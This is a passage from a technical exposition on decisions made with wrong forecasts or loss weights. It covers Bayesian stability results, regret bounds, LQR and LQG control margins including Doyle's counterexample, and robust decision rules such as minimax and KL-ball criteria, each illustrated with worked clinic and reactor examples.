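Kadane and Chuang prove that this problem is unstable exactly when the critical probability, here 90%, lies strictly between the probability that the level is below the limit and the probability that it is at or below the limit. This can happen only if the level has a positive probability of being exactly at the limit. If the levels are spread smoothly, a tiny shift moves only a tiny probability across the limit, and the problem is strongly stable.

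### When the decision depends on data

Later work looked for necessary and sufficient conditions. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, separate two versions of strong stability. In the weaker one, the decision-maker's prior stays fixed while the truth approaches it, and in the stronger one both move. They quote a theorem by Salinetti for the weaker version. Under a mild continuity condition, a problem is stable if and only if, for every sequence of true priors that approaches the decision-maker's, there are nearly optimal decisions that stay bounded. Stanca's example fails this test because the best estimate grows without bound.

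Kadane and Srinivasan also assume that the loss multiplied by the likelihood of the data is bounded. Squared error can meet this condition even though it is unbounded. If a measurement has normally distributed errors, the likelihood of values far from the measurement falls much faster than the squared error grows, so a mistake in the far tail of the prior has little effect. But this relies on the model of the measurement, which Kadane and Chuang had declined to trust more than the prior.

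Letting decisions depend on data can also create instability. *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) gives an example with a bounded, continuous loss. A decision-maker estimates a quantity that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and her loss is the squared error. She sees only a light that comes on when the quantity is at least 0.5. The light is always on, so her best estimate is 0.75, with an expected loss of 0.0625. If she believes the lower value is 0.499, she thinks the light distinguishes the two values, and she estimates 1 whenever it is on. Her expected loss is then 0.125. Her regret is 0.0625, and it would be the same if she believed the lower value was 0.4999. This doesn't contradict Kadane and Chuang's theorem, which covers fixed decisions. Here the decision-maker follows a policy based on the light, so her estimate can jump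 when the quantity changes slightly.

Kara and Yüksel prove that the problem goes away if the instrument's readings change smoothly with the quantity, as they do with ordinary measurement noise. It also goes away for any instrument if the prior converges in total variation. Someone who learns the prior from records often can't rely on this second condition, because the distribution of the records converges to the true one in Kadane and Chuang's sense but in general not in total variation.

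Closeness in total variation protects a policy on average, but not after every possible observation. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, explain that conclusions drawn from data can be extremely sensitive to the prior, because the worst prior is chosen after seeing the data and may give those data a very low probability. Suppose a clinic's forecast leaves out a condition that affects 1 patient in 1,000. Everyone with the condition has a stroke, and nobody else does. A blood marker appears in every patient with the condition and in 1 in 1,000 of the others. A patient with the marker has a true stroke risk of about 50%, but the clinic thinks her risk is zero and waits, with a regret of 4. Only about 2 patients in 1,000 have the marker, so the average regret is 0.008, well within the total variation bound of 0.018.

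### A bound for both errors

Stability describes what happens in the limit, not how much regret errors of a given size can cause. The separate bounds for the forecast and the weights combine easily into a single bound on that regret.

Assume that the true loss lies between 0 and M, that the designers' loss is within ε of it for every action and outcome, and that the action doesn't affect the outcome. Let a be the action with the lowest expected loss under Q and L̂, and b the one with the lowest under P and L. Replacing P by Q and then L by L̂ changes the expected loss of each action by at most M × TV(P, Q) + ε. By the designers' figures, a is at least as good as b, so

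Regret(a) ≤ 2 × [M × TV(P, Q) + ε]

Designers who don't know the true range of losses can use the range of their own loss function instead. The proof then replaces the loss first and the distribution second.

The bound can't be lowered in general. Suppose a missed event and an unneeded intervention each cause a loss of 10, and the designers understate the loss from intervening by 1 and overstate the loss from waiting by 1. At a forecast of 40%, they compute an expected loss of 5 for each action and choose to intervene. If the true risk is 35%, intervening has an expected loss of 6.5 and waiting has 3.5. The regret is 3, which equals the bound of 2 × (10 × 0.05 + 1).

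More data may reduce the first term but not the second. Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic global robustness in Bayesian decision theory*, consider engineers who must choose the height of a dam from 100 records of peak water levels. A convenient loss function gives a height of 4.5 metres, while others that the engineers consider plausible give heights from 2.7 to 7.7 metres. The regret from using the convenient one could be as high as 19.5, compared with an expected loss of about 66. More records would leave this maximum regret at about 20, because the loss functions have different optimal heights even when the distribution of peak water levels is known exactly.

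In another of Abraham and Cadre's examples, the candidate loss functions differ only in how they weigh overestimates against underestimates. A decision-maker who knew the true value would report it under any of these functions, so the weights matter only while she is uncertain. The largest possible regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of observations, n, grows.

Errors accumulate over a sequence of decisions. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, study a decision-maker who has the wrong loss function and the wrong model of how each state leads to the next. They split her regret into the difference between her policy's performance in the true problem and in the assumed one, and the difference between the best achievable performance in each. They prove that, under smoothness conditions, her regret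 is at most proportional to the errors in the loss function and the model, with the model error measured by Wasserstein distance.

With total variation distance, the same split gives a simple formula. Suppose each step's loss lies between 0 and M and counts β times as much as the loss one step earlier. If TV is the largest error in any one-step forecast, then

Regret ≤ 2 × [ε/(1 − β) + β × M × TV/(1 − β)²]

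The forecast-error term has the squared denominator because a mistaken forecast of the next state affects every later step. With β = 0.9, the limit is 20ε + 180M × TV. The total loss can't exceed 10M, so the limit is useless once one-step forecasts are off by more than 5.6 percentage points.

### How two harmless errors combine

The regret from both errors together can exceed the sum of the regrets from each error alone, even though the combined bound is a sum. The clinic's true cost ratio is 9 to 1, so it should intervene above 10%, but the designers wrote 4 to 1, so it intervenes above 20%. The clinic built its score when 10% of patients had strokes. The base rate then rises to 20%, and nothing else about patients with and without strokes changes. For a patient with a score of 15%, Elkan's correction multiplies the odds by 2.25, which gives a true risk of 28.4%. With either error alone,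 the clinic would still correctly intervene, because 28.4% is above 20% and 15% is above 10%. With both errors, it compares 15% with 20% and fails to intervene.

If the base rate had fallen to 5% instead, her true risk would be 7.7%. The table gives the clinic's decision about her in each case. "Wrong weights only" means the clinic has corrected the score.

| Errors | Rise to 20%: decision | Regret | Fall to 5%: decision | Regret |
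|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intervene | 0 | Wait | 0 |
| Outdated score only | Intervene | 0 | Intervene | 0.23 |
| Wrong weights only | Intervene | 0 | Wait | 0 |
| Both | Wait | 1.84 | Wait | 0 |

After the rise, neither error alone changes the decision. The outdated score of 15% is still above the right threshold, and the correct risk of 28.4% is still above the wrong threshold of 20%. But the outdated score is below the wrong threshold, so with both errors the clinic withholds treatment from a patient who needs it. After the fall, the errors cancel, so correcting only the weights would make the decision about her worse.

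Before the change, when the base rate was 10%, the patient's true risk was 15%, and the wrong weights led the clinic to wait, which had a regret of 0.5. An analyst who measured the regret from the weights then would have found less than a third of the regret they caused after the base rate rose.

A short formula explains the pattern. Write p for the true risk, q for the score, t for the right threshold and t̂ for the one in use. If the clinic wrongly waits,

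Regret = 10 × [(p − q) + (t̂ − t) − (t̂ − q)]

The first term is how far the score understates the risk, the second is how much too high the threshold is, and the third is how far the score falls below the threshold in use. For this patient, the regret is 10 × (0.134 + 0.100 − 0.050) = 1.84. Only the two errors together are large enough to change the decision. When the score overstates the risk, the first term is negative and offsets the second.

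The third term can only reduce regret, so regret is at most 10 × (|p − q| + |t̂ − t|), or 2.34 here. The limits for the two errors therefore add up, but the actual regret from both errors can exceed the sum of the regrets from each alone. After the rise, the largest regret for any patient is 1.0 with either the outdated score or the wrong weights alone. With both errors, a patient with a score just under 20% has a true risk of 36% and a regret of 2.6, which separate tests of the score and the weights would miss.

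### Weights tuned in one environment

Designers can also create compensating errors without noticing. Suppose a clinic uses the same score at a base rate of 5%. Staff try several thresholds and keep the one with the best results, 19%, which is also the threshold Elkan's correction would give. Someone who reads this threshold as a judgment of harm will conclude that a missed stroke is only about 4.3 times as bad as an unneeded intervention. The clinic makes the right decisions while the base rate stays at 5%. If the rate returns to 10%, the score becomes accurate, so the error in the weights implied by the 19% threshold is no longer offset, and regret can be up to 0.9 for patients whose risk is just under 19%.

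An analyst can't detect this problem from good decisions, because expected loss depends only on the products of probabilities and losses. Abraham and Cadre point out that any error in a prior can be rewritten as an error in the loss, by multiplying the loss by the ratio of the two priors. They cite Rubin's proof that, under weak axioms for rational choice, the prior and the loss can't be separated.

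Correlations between harms can hide an error in the weights even when every forecast is exact. Suppose a day in hospital and a day of lost work are equally bad, and every operation a hospital offers causes two days of lost work for each day in hospital. Designers who ignore lost work but give each hospital day a weight of 3 will calculate the correct total loss for every operation. Then surgeons introduce a new technique that causes one day in hospital and ten days of lost work, as an alternative to an operation that causes three days in hospital and six of lost work. The designers choose the new technique because they calculate a loss of 3 for it and 9 for the old operation, but the true losses are 11 and 9.

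The designers' loss had no error for any operation they could have tested, but its error for the new one is 8. An ε measured in one environment therefore bounds the error only for the combinations of harms that occur there. This is why inverse reward design, a method for inferring what designers want, treats their weights as evidence only about the environment they had in mind.

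## Results from control engineering

In most of the examples so far, a wrong decision does harm only once. A controller acts on the same system repeatedly, and each action changes the state it faces next, so the effects of a small error in its model can grow until the system becomes unstable. Control engineers have exact results on how large an error an expected-loss rule can tolerate under these conditions and how the weights affect that limit.

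### The linear quadratic regulator

The standard problem describes a system by its state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed, each measured as a deviation from its target. The controller applies an input u, and the model assumes that

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + random disturbance

The matrix A describes how the state moves by itself, and B how it responds to the input. Together with the distribution of the disturbance, they are the forecast. The designers choose a loss per unit of time:

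loss = xᵀW_x x + uᵀW_u u

The matrix W_x contains the outcome weights on deviations, and W_u contains those on effort. (Engineers call these matrices Q and R, but Q already stands for the forecast.) The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, minimises the expected long-run loss when sensors measure the whole state exactly. It sets u = −Kx, where the gain K depends on A, B and the weights.

Take a chemical reactor that gives off more heat as it gets hotter. Let x be its temperature in degrees above the target. Left alone, a deviation grows at x degrees per minute, and cooling of u slows this by u degrees per minute, so dx/dt = x − u. If the loss is wx² + u², the rule sets u = kx with

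k = 1 + √(1 + w)

With w = 8, k is 4, so dx/dt = −3x and the deviation dies away.

LQR stabilises the modelled system for any weights that meet three conditions, which Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) also assume in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*. First, the input must be able to influence every motion that would not die out on its own. Second, each of those motions must affect the loss. Third, the loss must penalise effort in every direction. Without the second condition, the loss could omit an attribute that stability depends on. In the reactor, any positive w, even one in a million, gives a gain above 2. But if w is exactly zero, doing nothing minimises the loss, and the temperature runs away.

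The choice of weights still affects the loss when the system is stable. After a deviation of 1 degree, the total loss under gain k is (w + k²)/(2(k − 1)), where w is the true weight. If w is 8, the best gain is 4, which gives a loss of 4. A designer who chooses a weight close to zero gets a gain of about 2 and a loss of about 6. Choosing a weight of 80 gives a gain of 10 and also a loss of 6, and the loss grows without limit as the chosen weight increases further.

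### Gain and phase margins

A gain margin is the range of factors by which the input's actual effect can differ from its modeled effect without making the loop unstable. If the reactor's pump delivers m times the expected cooling, then dx/dt = (1 − mk)x, which is stable when m is above 1/k. Since k is always above 2, the reactor stays stable if the pump delivers at least half the expected cooling, with no upper limit.

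A phase margin is the largest lag the loop can tolerate, measured as an angle, where 360° is a full cycle of an oscillation. Lag matters because a correction that arrives late enough pushes in the wrong direction.

LQR guarantees a gain margin from one half to infinity and a phase margin of 60°, a sixth of a cycle. For one input, the proof needs only Kalman's inequality, which *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) derives for any LQR design. Let L(jω) be the complex number that describes how an oscillation of frequency ω changes in size and timing on one trip around the loop. The loop is on the edge of instability when L(jω) = −1, because the oscillation then sustains itself. Kalman's inequality is

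|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω

so L never comes within a distance of 1 from −1. Multiplying the gain by m can cause instability only if L equals −1/m at some frequency. That point is less than 1 away from −1 whenever m is above one half, so L can't be there. An extra lag of φ can cause instability only if L lies on the circle of radius 1 around zero, at an angle φ from −1. The distance to −1 is then 2 sin(φ/2), which is less than 1 for any lag below 60°.

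*Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) gives the same margins for each input channel of a system with several inputs. Aircraft designers find the guarantee useful because an aircraft's behaviour changes with speed and altitude. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) studies how to control an unwanted rolling oscillation. At the flight condition tested in that paper, a rival method had margins as large as LQR's, but LQR's input margins hold at every flight condition for which engineers compute a design.

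Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, proved that the guarantee also holds for nonlinear systems, with or without random disturbances, if the input enters the dynamics linearly and its cost is quadratic. In their analysis, penalising the fourth power of the input instead of its square raises the lower limit on the gain from 1/2 to 3/4.

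The margins shrink when a gain error and a lag occur together. The guarantee then requires m cos φ to exceed one half, where m is the fraction of its expected effect that the input has and φ is the lag. With a lag of 45°, the input must have at least 71% of its expected effect. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) therefore recommends measuring tolerance to simultaneous changes.

A phase margin is also a share of a cycle, not a length of time. The reactor tolerates a delay of about 36 seconds when the weight on temperature is close to zero, 20 seconds when it is 8, and 9 seconds when it is 80. Heavier weights make the controller react faster, so the same delay is a larger share of a cycle.

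The guarantee also assumes that the controller acts continuously. Suppose it can change the cooling only at intervals, and the weight on temperature is tiny. If an uncorrected deviation would double between changes, the loop stays stable for gain factors from 0.67 to 2. If it would grow tenfold, the range narrows to 0.91 to 1.11.

### Doyle's counterexample

Sensors rarely measure the whole state. In the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, the controller receives noisy measurements of part of the state. A Kalman filter combines these measurements with the model's predictions to estimate the whole state, and the controller applies the LQR gain to the estimate as if it were exact. If the model is correct and the noise is normally distributed, this gives the lowest possible expected loss.

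Engineers had reason to hope that the LQR margins would carry over. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that they don't. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His example has two states, of which the sensor measures only one:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + disturbance

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + disturbance

measurement = x₁ + noise

The same disturbance, with intensity s, enters both equations, and the measurement noise has intensity 1. The loss is w(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by f, and the filter corrects each estimate by d times the error in its predicted measurement, where

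f = 2 + √(4 + w) and d = 2 + √(4 + s)

Now let the input have m times the effect that the model assumes. A linear system is stable only if every coefficient of a certain polynomial is positive. Here the constant term is 1 + df − m × df. When the model is right, m is 1, the two large terms cancel, and 1 is left over. The loop is therefore unstable if m reaches

1 + 1/(df)

With w and s both equal to 1, d and f are both 4.24, and an input 5.6% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. The remaining stability conditions set a lower limit of about 0.92 on the gain factor, so an input 8% weaker than expected also makes it unstable. If the sensors measured both states, the system would remain stable with the same weights at any gain factor above 0.47.

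Larger weights and disturbances make the upper margin smaller:

| Weight w | Disturbance s | Increase in gain that causes instability |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The example applies to wrong weights as well as wrong forecasts. LQR guarantees its gain margin for all admissible weights, but with LQG the weights help determine how large a forecast error the loop can have and remain stable. Raising w to tighten control reduces that error. In Doyle's example, a lower weight on effort and a larger assumed disturbance both make the design more fragile, although he pointed out that engineers had often regarded them as ways to make a design less sensitive. He added that the margins can also vanish in systems that are stable without any control.

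The problem still occurs in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compared LQG controllers with a hand-tuned one for an alignment system like those at the LIGO observatories. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both of the designers' performance measures had a poor phase margin. The margins got worse as the designers put more weight on one of the measures, the distance at which the detector can observe merging neutron stars. The designers remedied this by including an explicit limit on sensitivity in the LQG problem.

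As another remedy, Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious disturbances. In his example, suppose the engineer designs the filter as though a disturbance of intensity one million entered only the second equation, where the input acts. With w = 1, the loop then tolerates gain factors from 0.52 to 6.05. The filter is no longer optimal for the real disturbances, so the expected loss is higher if the model is right.

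### The quadratic cost of small model errors

Doyle's result might suggest that nobody should use a plug-in controller with an estimated model. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Certainty equivalence is the control engineers' name for the plug-in rule. Mania and colleagues assume that the weights are right and that no matrix in the model is off by more than ε. They prove that, if ε is small enough, the controller stabilises the true system and

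extra expected loss ≤ C × ε²

for both LQR and LQG. The constant C depends on the system. Halving the model error therefore cuts the limit on the extra loss to a quarter.

The proof for LQR has two main steps. A small model error changes the gain by an amount roughly proportional to ε. The loss is lowest at the optimal gain, so near that gain it rises with the square of the gain error. In the reactor with w = 8, the extra loss from using gain k instead of 4 is exactly

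(k − 4)² / (2(k − 1))

The numerator gives the quadratic law. The denominator goes to zero as k falls to 1, where the cooling only just offsets the growth of the deviation. Suppose the engineer estimates the growth rate, whose true value is 1, and computes the gain from the estimate:

| Growth rate in the model | Gain | Extra loss (lowest achievable loss is 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.87 | 0.003 |
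| 0.8 | 3.74 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 2.83 | 0.38 |
| −2 | 1.46 | 6.9 |
| −3 | 1.12 | 34 |
| −3.5 | 1.00 | Unlimited |

Doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the extra loss, as expected from the theorem. The loss grows much faster for the larger errors in the table, and at an error of 4.5 the reactor runs away. The LQR margins don't prevent this because they cover errors in the effect of the input, but not every error in the system's own motion.

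The weights determine how large a model error makes the reactor run away. With w = 0.1, it runs away if the modeled growth rate is 0.45 or less, which is an error of at least 0.55. With w = 8, an error nearly twice as large raises the loss less than 10% above the lowest achievable loss.

*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) extends the quadratic law to losses that can give some directions of the state no weight, again only for model errors within a stated radius. Applying the best full-information policy to an estimate of the state is generally not optimal outside linear systems with quadratic losses, even with a correct model. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) bound the resulting loss for smooth costs and dynamics in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*.

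### Why the quadratic law doesn't contradict Doyle

Mania and colleagues proved that, for a fixed system, some positive error is small enough for the plug-in controller to work. This is consistent with Doyle's proof that no positive error is small enough for every system, because the tolerable error varies between systems and can be arbitrarily small. In Doyle's example, the plug-in controller works for gain errors below about 5% when w and s equal 1, but only for errors below about 0.01% when both equal 10,000.

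Mania and colleagues address Doyle's result by explaining that a gain margin holds uniformly over a class of errors, whereas their bounds depend on the particular system and can be very small. In their LQG theorem, the permitted error shrinks with the eleventh power of Γ, which is 1 plus the norm of the largest matrix describing the system and its optimal controller. If Γ is 3 and every other factor is 1, the theorem covers errors of up to about 6 in a million. The true limit may be much larger, since the proof uses loose inequalities.

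Lee and colleagues connect the two results with a discrete-time example modelled on Doyle's. The unknown quantity is the strength of the input, and a number σ sets both the cost of effort and the variance of the measurement noise. When σ is small, the extra loss from a sufficiently small error ε in the strength is approximately

1,024 × σ^(−3/2) × ε²

The law is quadratic for every positive σ, but dividing σ by 100 multiplies the coefficient by 1,000, so fragile systems need more data. Lee and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the worst-case extra loss, over systems close to the true one, of any method that learns a linear controller from N recorded runs. The limit is proportional to 1/N. With enough data, the plug-in controller's extra loss falls at the same rate and is about twice the limit. A fragile system is therefore hard for every learning method, however it processes the records.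 *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) gives a similar bound for plug-in controllers when sensors measure the full state.

### Paying for guaranteed stability

An engineer who knows only that the model error is at most ε can choose a controller guaranteed to work for every system within ε of the model. Control engineers call this robust synthesis. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent later adapted robust control to economic policy.

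Suppose w is 0.1 and the engineer's best estimate of the reactor's growth rate is 0.45, but the rate could be as high as 1. The plug-in gain is 1.00, which is the best choice if the estimate is right but fails to control the reactor if the rate is 1. A robust design uses the gain computed for a rate of 1, which is 2.05. This guarantees stability across the whole range, but if the estimate is right, the loss is 34% higher than with the plug-in gain.

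Mania and colleagues compare their result with a robust method for LQR by Dean and colleagues. The limit on the robust method's extra loss is proportional to ε instead of ε², so the limit is looser for very small errors. But it holds for larger errors, and its constant depends less severely on the system. Estimation error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so a hundred times as much data divides the limit on the extra loss by 100 for the plug-in controller and by 10 for the robust one. Because these are upper limits, they don't prove that the plug-in controller does better. Mania and colleagues note that Dean and colleagues' experiments showed the same pattern, since the plug-in controller did better when the error was small but was more likely to fail when the error was larger.

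In *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems*, Zheng, Furieri and colleagues (2020) found a similar trade-off for LQG. Their robust controller stabilises every system within the assumed error, and its extra loss grows at most linearly with that error when the error is small. But their method requires a system that is stable without control, so it doesn't cover Doyle's example.

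Robustness can also help when stability isn't at stake. In *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, Martin and Belgioioso (2026) assume that the engineer knows the dynamics exactly but has only samples of the noise. Their controller minimises the worst expected loss over all noise distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the samples. If the true distribution is within that distance and ρ is small, the extra loss is at most roughly proportional to ρ. In a simulation over five time steps with 50 or 100 samples, a small ρ reduced the true loss because it offset the optimizer's curse. With many more samples, any increase in ρ raised the loss.

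### What carries over to one-off decisions

The quadratic law holds, with or without feedback, wherever the best action is at the bottom of a smooth curve and a small forecast error moves the chosen action only slightly. This is why the pharmacy that ordered 140 doses instead of 142 lost only 0.2. The square law for the clinic's average regret is another example.

The kind of instability Doyle described requires both feedback and losses with no upper limit. The clinic can lose at most 9 on a patient, and a mistake about one patient doesn't make the next patient's risk harder to manage.

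Feedback also protects against errors that a one-off plan can't correct. Suppose the reactor starts 1 degree too hot, and the engineer computes the entire cooling schedule in advance from the model. If the pump delivers 1% less cooling than expected, the uncorrected part of the deviation grows, and after five minutes the reactor is about 1.5 degrees too hot. A controller that measures the temperature and applies a gain of 4 reduces the deviation to about a thousandth of a degree in the same time, even if the pump delivers 40% less than expected.

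A clinic that refits its score without allowing for treatment also creates a feedback loop, even though it decides about each patient only once. Suppose it refits every year, a group of patients has a 16% risk of stroke without treatment, and the intervention prevents every stroke. After a year of treatment, the new score is 0%, so the clinic waits. After a year without treatment, the score is 16%, so it intervenes again. It alternates indefinitely, with a regret of 0.6 per patient every second year, although each new score exactly matches the previous year's records.

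## Decision rules that allow for a wrong model

A clinic that doubts its forecast can replace the single distribution Q with an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions any of which might be true, and look for an action that does acceptably under all of them. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing such an action, and these rules can recommend opposite actions for the same patient.

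### One patient and three rules

Suppose a patient's forecast risk of stroke is 8%, and the clinic thinks her true risk could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. The losses are still 9 for a missed stroke and 1 for an unneeded intervention.

| | Intervene | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the risk is 8% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Highest expected loss from 3% to 13% | 0.97 (at 3%) | 1.17 (at 13%) |
| Highest regret from 3% to 13% | 0.70 (at 3%) | 0.30 (at 13%) |

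Under the expected-loss rule, the clinic waits, because waiting has an expected loss of 0.72 and intervening has one of 0.92. Under the minimax rule, it intervenes, because that action has the lowest worst-case expected loss. This guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.97 wherever in the range the true risk lies. Under the minimax regret rule, the clinic waits, which guarantees that its expected loss is never more than 0.30 above that of the best action for the patient's true risk.

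Minimax regret agrees with the expected-loss rule for any forecast q if the range is symmetric around q. If the forecast could be off by ε in either direction and the threshold lies within the range, the highest regret is 10 × (q + ε − 0.10) from waiting and 10 × (0.10 − q + ε) from intervening. Waiting has the lower maximum regret exactly when q is below 10%. Minimax instead lowers the threshold to 0.10 − 0.8ε. With an error of up to 5 percentage points, the threshold is 6%, the same as if the cost of a missed stroke had been exaggerated to give a cost ratio of nearly 16 to 1.

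Minimax also depends on parts of the loss function that don't affect the other two rules. Suppose patients who wouldn't have a stroke need some other treatment that adds 3 to their loss whether or not the clinic intervenes. The regrets stay the same, but the highest expected loss becomes 3.88 for intervening and 3.78 for waiting, so the minimax rule now waits. Designers who use minimax therefore have to get the total losses right as well as the differences between actions.

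### Sets of priors and sets of distributions

Wald interpreted minimax as a game against an opponent who chooses the worst possible state of the world. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, object that this opponent ignores all evidence about which states are plausible. Γ-minimax is a compromise in which the decision-maker names a set Γ of priors and chooses the procedure that minimises the highest average risk across those priors. This is a Bayes rule if Γ contains one prior and Wald's minimax if Γ contains every prior. A conditional version minimises the highest expected loss given the observed data.

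Economists reached a similar rule from the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and no single probability for the second urn can explain that. A set of probabilities can explain it if people judge each bet by its worst case. If the share of red in the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the worst-case chance of winning is 40% for either colour, compared with 50% from the first urn. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989.

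Distributionally robust optimization applies the same principle to a set of distributions close to the observed data, with distance measured by KL divergence, total variation, Wasserstein distance or something similar. Its users choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set. That action's true expected loss can't exceed the computed worst case if the true distribution is in the set, but there is no guarantee if it is outside.

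### The worst case in a KL ball

A popular set contains every distribution P with KL(P, Q) ≤ C, where the decision-maker chooses the radius C. She can find the highest expected loss in this set without searching through distributions. The worst-case distribution multiplies the forecast probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss:

P*(y) = Q(y) e^(L(a, y)/λ) / E_Q[e^(L(a, Y)/λ)]

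A smaller λ tilts the forecast further towards high losses. The highest expected loss is

max_P E_P[L(a, Y)] = min_{λ>0} { λ ln E_Q[e^(L(a, Y)/λ)] + λC }

The right-hand side is the dual of the original problem, and it requires a search over only one number. To prove that it is an upper limit, substitute the formula for P* into the definition of KL divergence:

KL(P, P*) = KL(P, Q) − E_P[L(a, Y)]/λ + ln E_Q[e^(L(a, Y)/λ)]

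A KL divergence is never negative. Rearranging gives

E_P[L(a, Y)] ≤ λ ln E_Q[e^(L(a, Y)/λ)] + λ KL(P, Q)

and KL(P, Q) is at most C inside the set. Every positive λ therefore gives a valid limit. Unless C is very large, some λ puts P* exactly on the edge of the set, and P* then reaches the limit. Watson and Holmes credit Hansen and Sargent with the solution for linear systems with normal noise, and Breuer and Csiszár with the extension to arbitrary distributions.

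For the patient with a forecast of 8%, a radius of 0.0145 allows risks from 3.8% to 13%. If the clinic waits, the best λ is 16.6. The tilt multiplies the odds of a stroke by e^(9/16.6), or 1.72, which raises the risk to 13%. The two terms of the dual, 0.929 and 0.241, add up to 1.17, the worst-case loss from waiting. If the clinic intervenes, the loss comes from patients who would have been fine, so the tilt lowers the risk to 3.8%. The worst-case distribution depends on the action, so the clinic can't reproduce the rule by using one pessimistic forecast for every action.

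A KL ball allows much larger proportional errors for rare events than for common ones. The radius that raises a risk of 8% to 13% raises a risk of 0.1% to about 1%. If the rare event is a death with a loss of 1,000, its contribution to expected loss rises from 1 to about 10. But if the forecast gives an event zero probability, so does every distribution in the ball, so the ball doesn't protect against outcomes that the forecaster left out. Total variation and Wasserstein sets can include distributions that give those outcomes positive probability.

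Watson and Holmes recommend examining how sensitive a decision is before replacing it. An analyst can enlarge the radius from zero and record when the minimax choice changes. For this patient, it changes from waiting to intervening at a radius of about 0.004, where the set runs from about 5.7% to 10.5%. They also suggest plotting each action's losses from highest to lowest, to show how much of the distribution consists of very bad outcomes. Comparing the actions at only one percentile can mislead. Waiting has a loss of 9 in the worst 8% of cases and zero in the rest, so its loss is 9 at the 95th percentile and zero at the 90th. Intervening has a loss of 1 at both, so a clinic would intervene if it compared the actions at the 95th percentile and wait if it compared them at the 90th.

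### Doubt about one model and doubt about all of them

A KL ball has a sharp edge. A distribution just inside it counts fully, and one just outside doesn't count at all. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences replace the edge with a penalty that grows with the distance. The decision-maker chooses the action that minimises

max_P { E_P[L(a, Y)] − λ KL(P, Q) } = λ ln E_Q[e^(L(a, Y)/λ)]

Here she chooses λ herself, setting it low if she strongly doubts the forecast. As λ grows, the criterion approaches expected loss. For the patient at 8%, the clinic waits if λ is above about 17 and intervenes if it is lower.

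*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) states that, for a wide class of penalties, expected loss under any true distribution is at most the criterion's value plus the penalty. With λ = 16.6, the criterion's value for waiting is 0.929. If the true risk is 20%, the penalty is 1.19, so expected loss is guaranteed to be at most 2.12, and the actual expected loss is 1.80. The ball of radius 0.0145 gives no guarantee at that risk.

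A decision-maker may also have several models. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* distinguishes risk, where the probabilities of outcomes are known, from ambiguity, where the right weight for each model is unknown. Under misspecification, the models' probabilities are wrong in unknown ways. A minimax rule over the listed models deals with ambiguity but assumes that one of them is right.

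Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop that assumption. They call the listed models structured, because each has a scientific or economic rationale. Around them they put all other distributions as a "protective belt", penalised by their distance from the nearest structured model. With a KL penalty and structured models Q_1, Q_2 and so on, the decision-maker minimises

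max_i λ ln E_{Q_i}[e^(L(a, Y)/λ)]

Suppose one model gives a patient a 6% risk of a stroke and another gives her 9%. A clinic that is unsure only which model is right will wait, because the worst-case expected loss is 0.81 for waiting and 0.94 for intervening. A clinic that also allows that both models may be wrong, with λ = 15, assigns a value of 1.07 to waiting and 0.94 to intervening, so it intervenes, even though waiting is the better action under both models.

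Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from axioms about two rankings. The first ranks one action above another only if it has the better multiplier value under every structured model, which leaves many pairs of actions unranked. The second ranks those pairs by comparing the actions' worst cases. The axioms show what kind of consistency the criterion requires, but they don't determine λ.

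### When doubt leaves the decision unchanged

Two papers from 2026 find that large doubts about a model need not change what a decision-maker does with the data. In *You've Got to Be Efficient*, Adusumilli (2026) describes an official deciding whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial run only in Pennsylvania. She has no prior for the drug's effect and doesn't know how well Pennsylvania represents the country. Adusumilli combines the trial's statistical model with every possible prior, then expands the resulting set to include every distribution within a fixed KL divergence of it. The best rule is the minimax rule for an exponentially tilted version of the loss.

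In large samples, the best rules for estimating the effect and for approving or rejecting the drug are the same as if the model were correct, whatever the radius. This is because the errors that the set allows are symmetric around the model, and so are the losses, so departing from the usual rule increases the worst-case loss. The loss for the approval decision is already a regret, which makes the result similar to the clinic's. Allowing for equal errors in both directions increases the worst-case regret without changing the choice.

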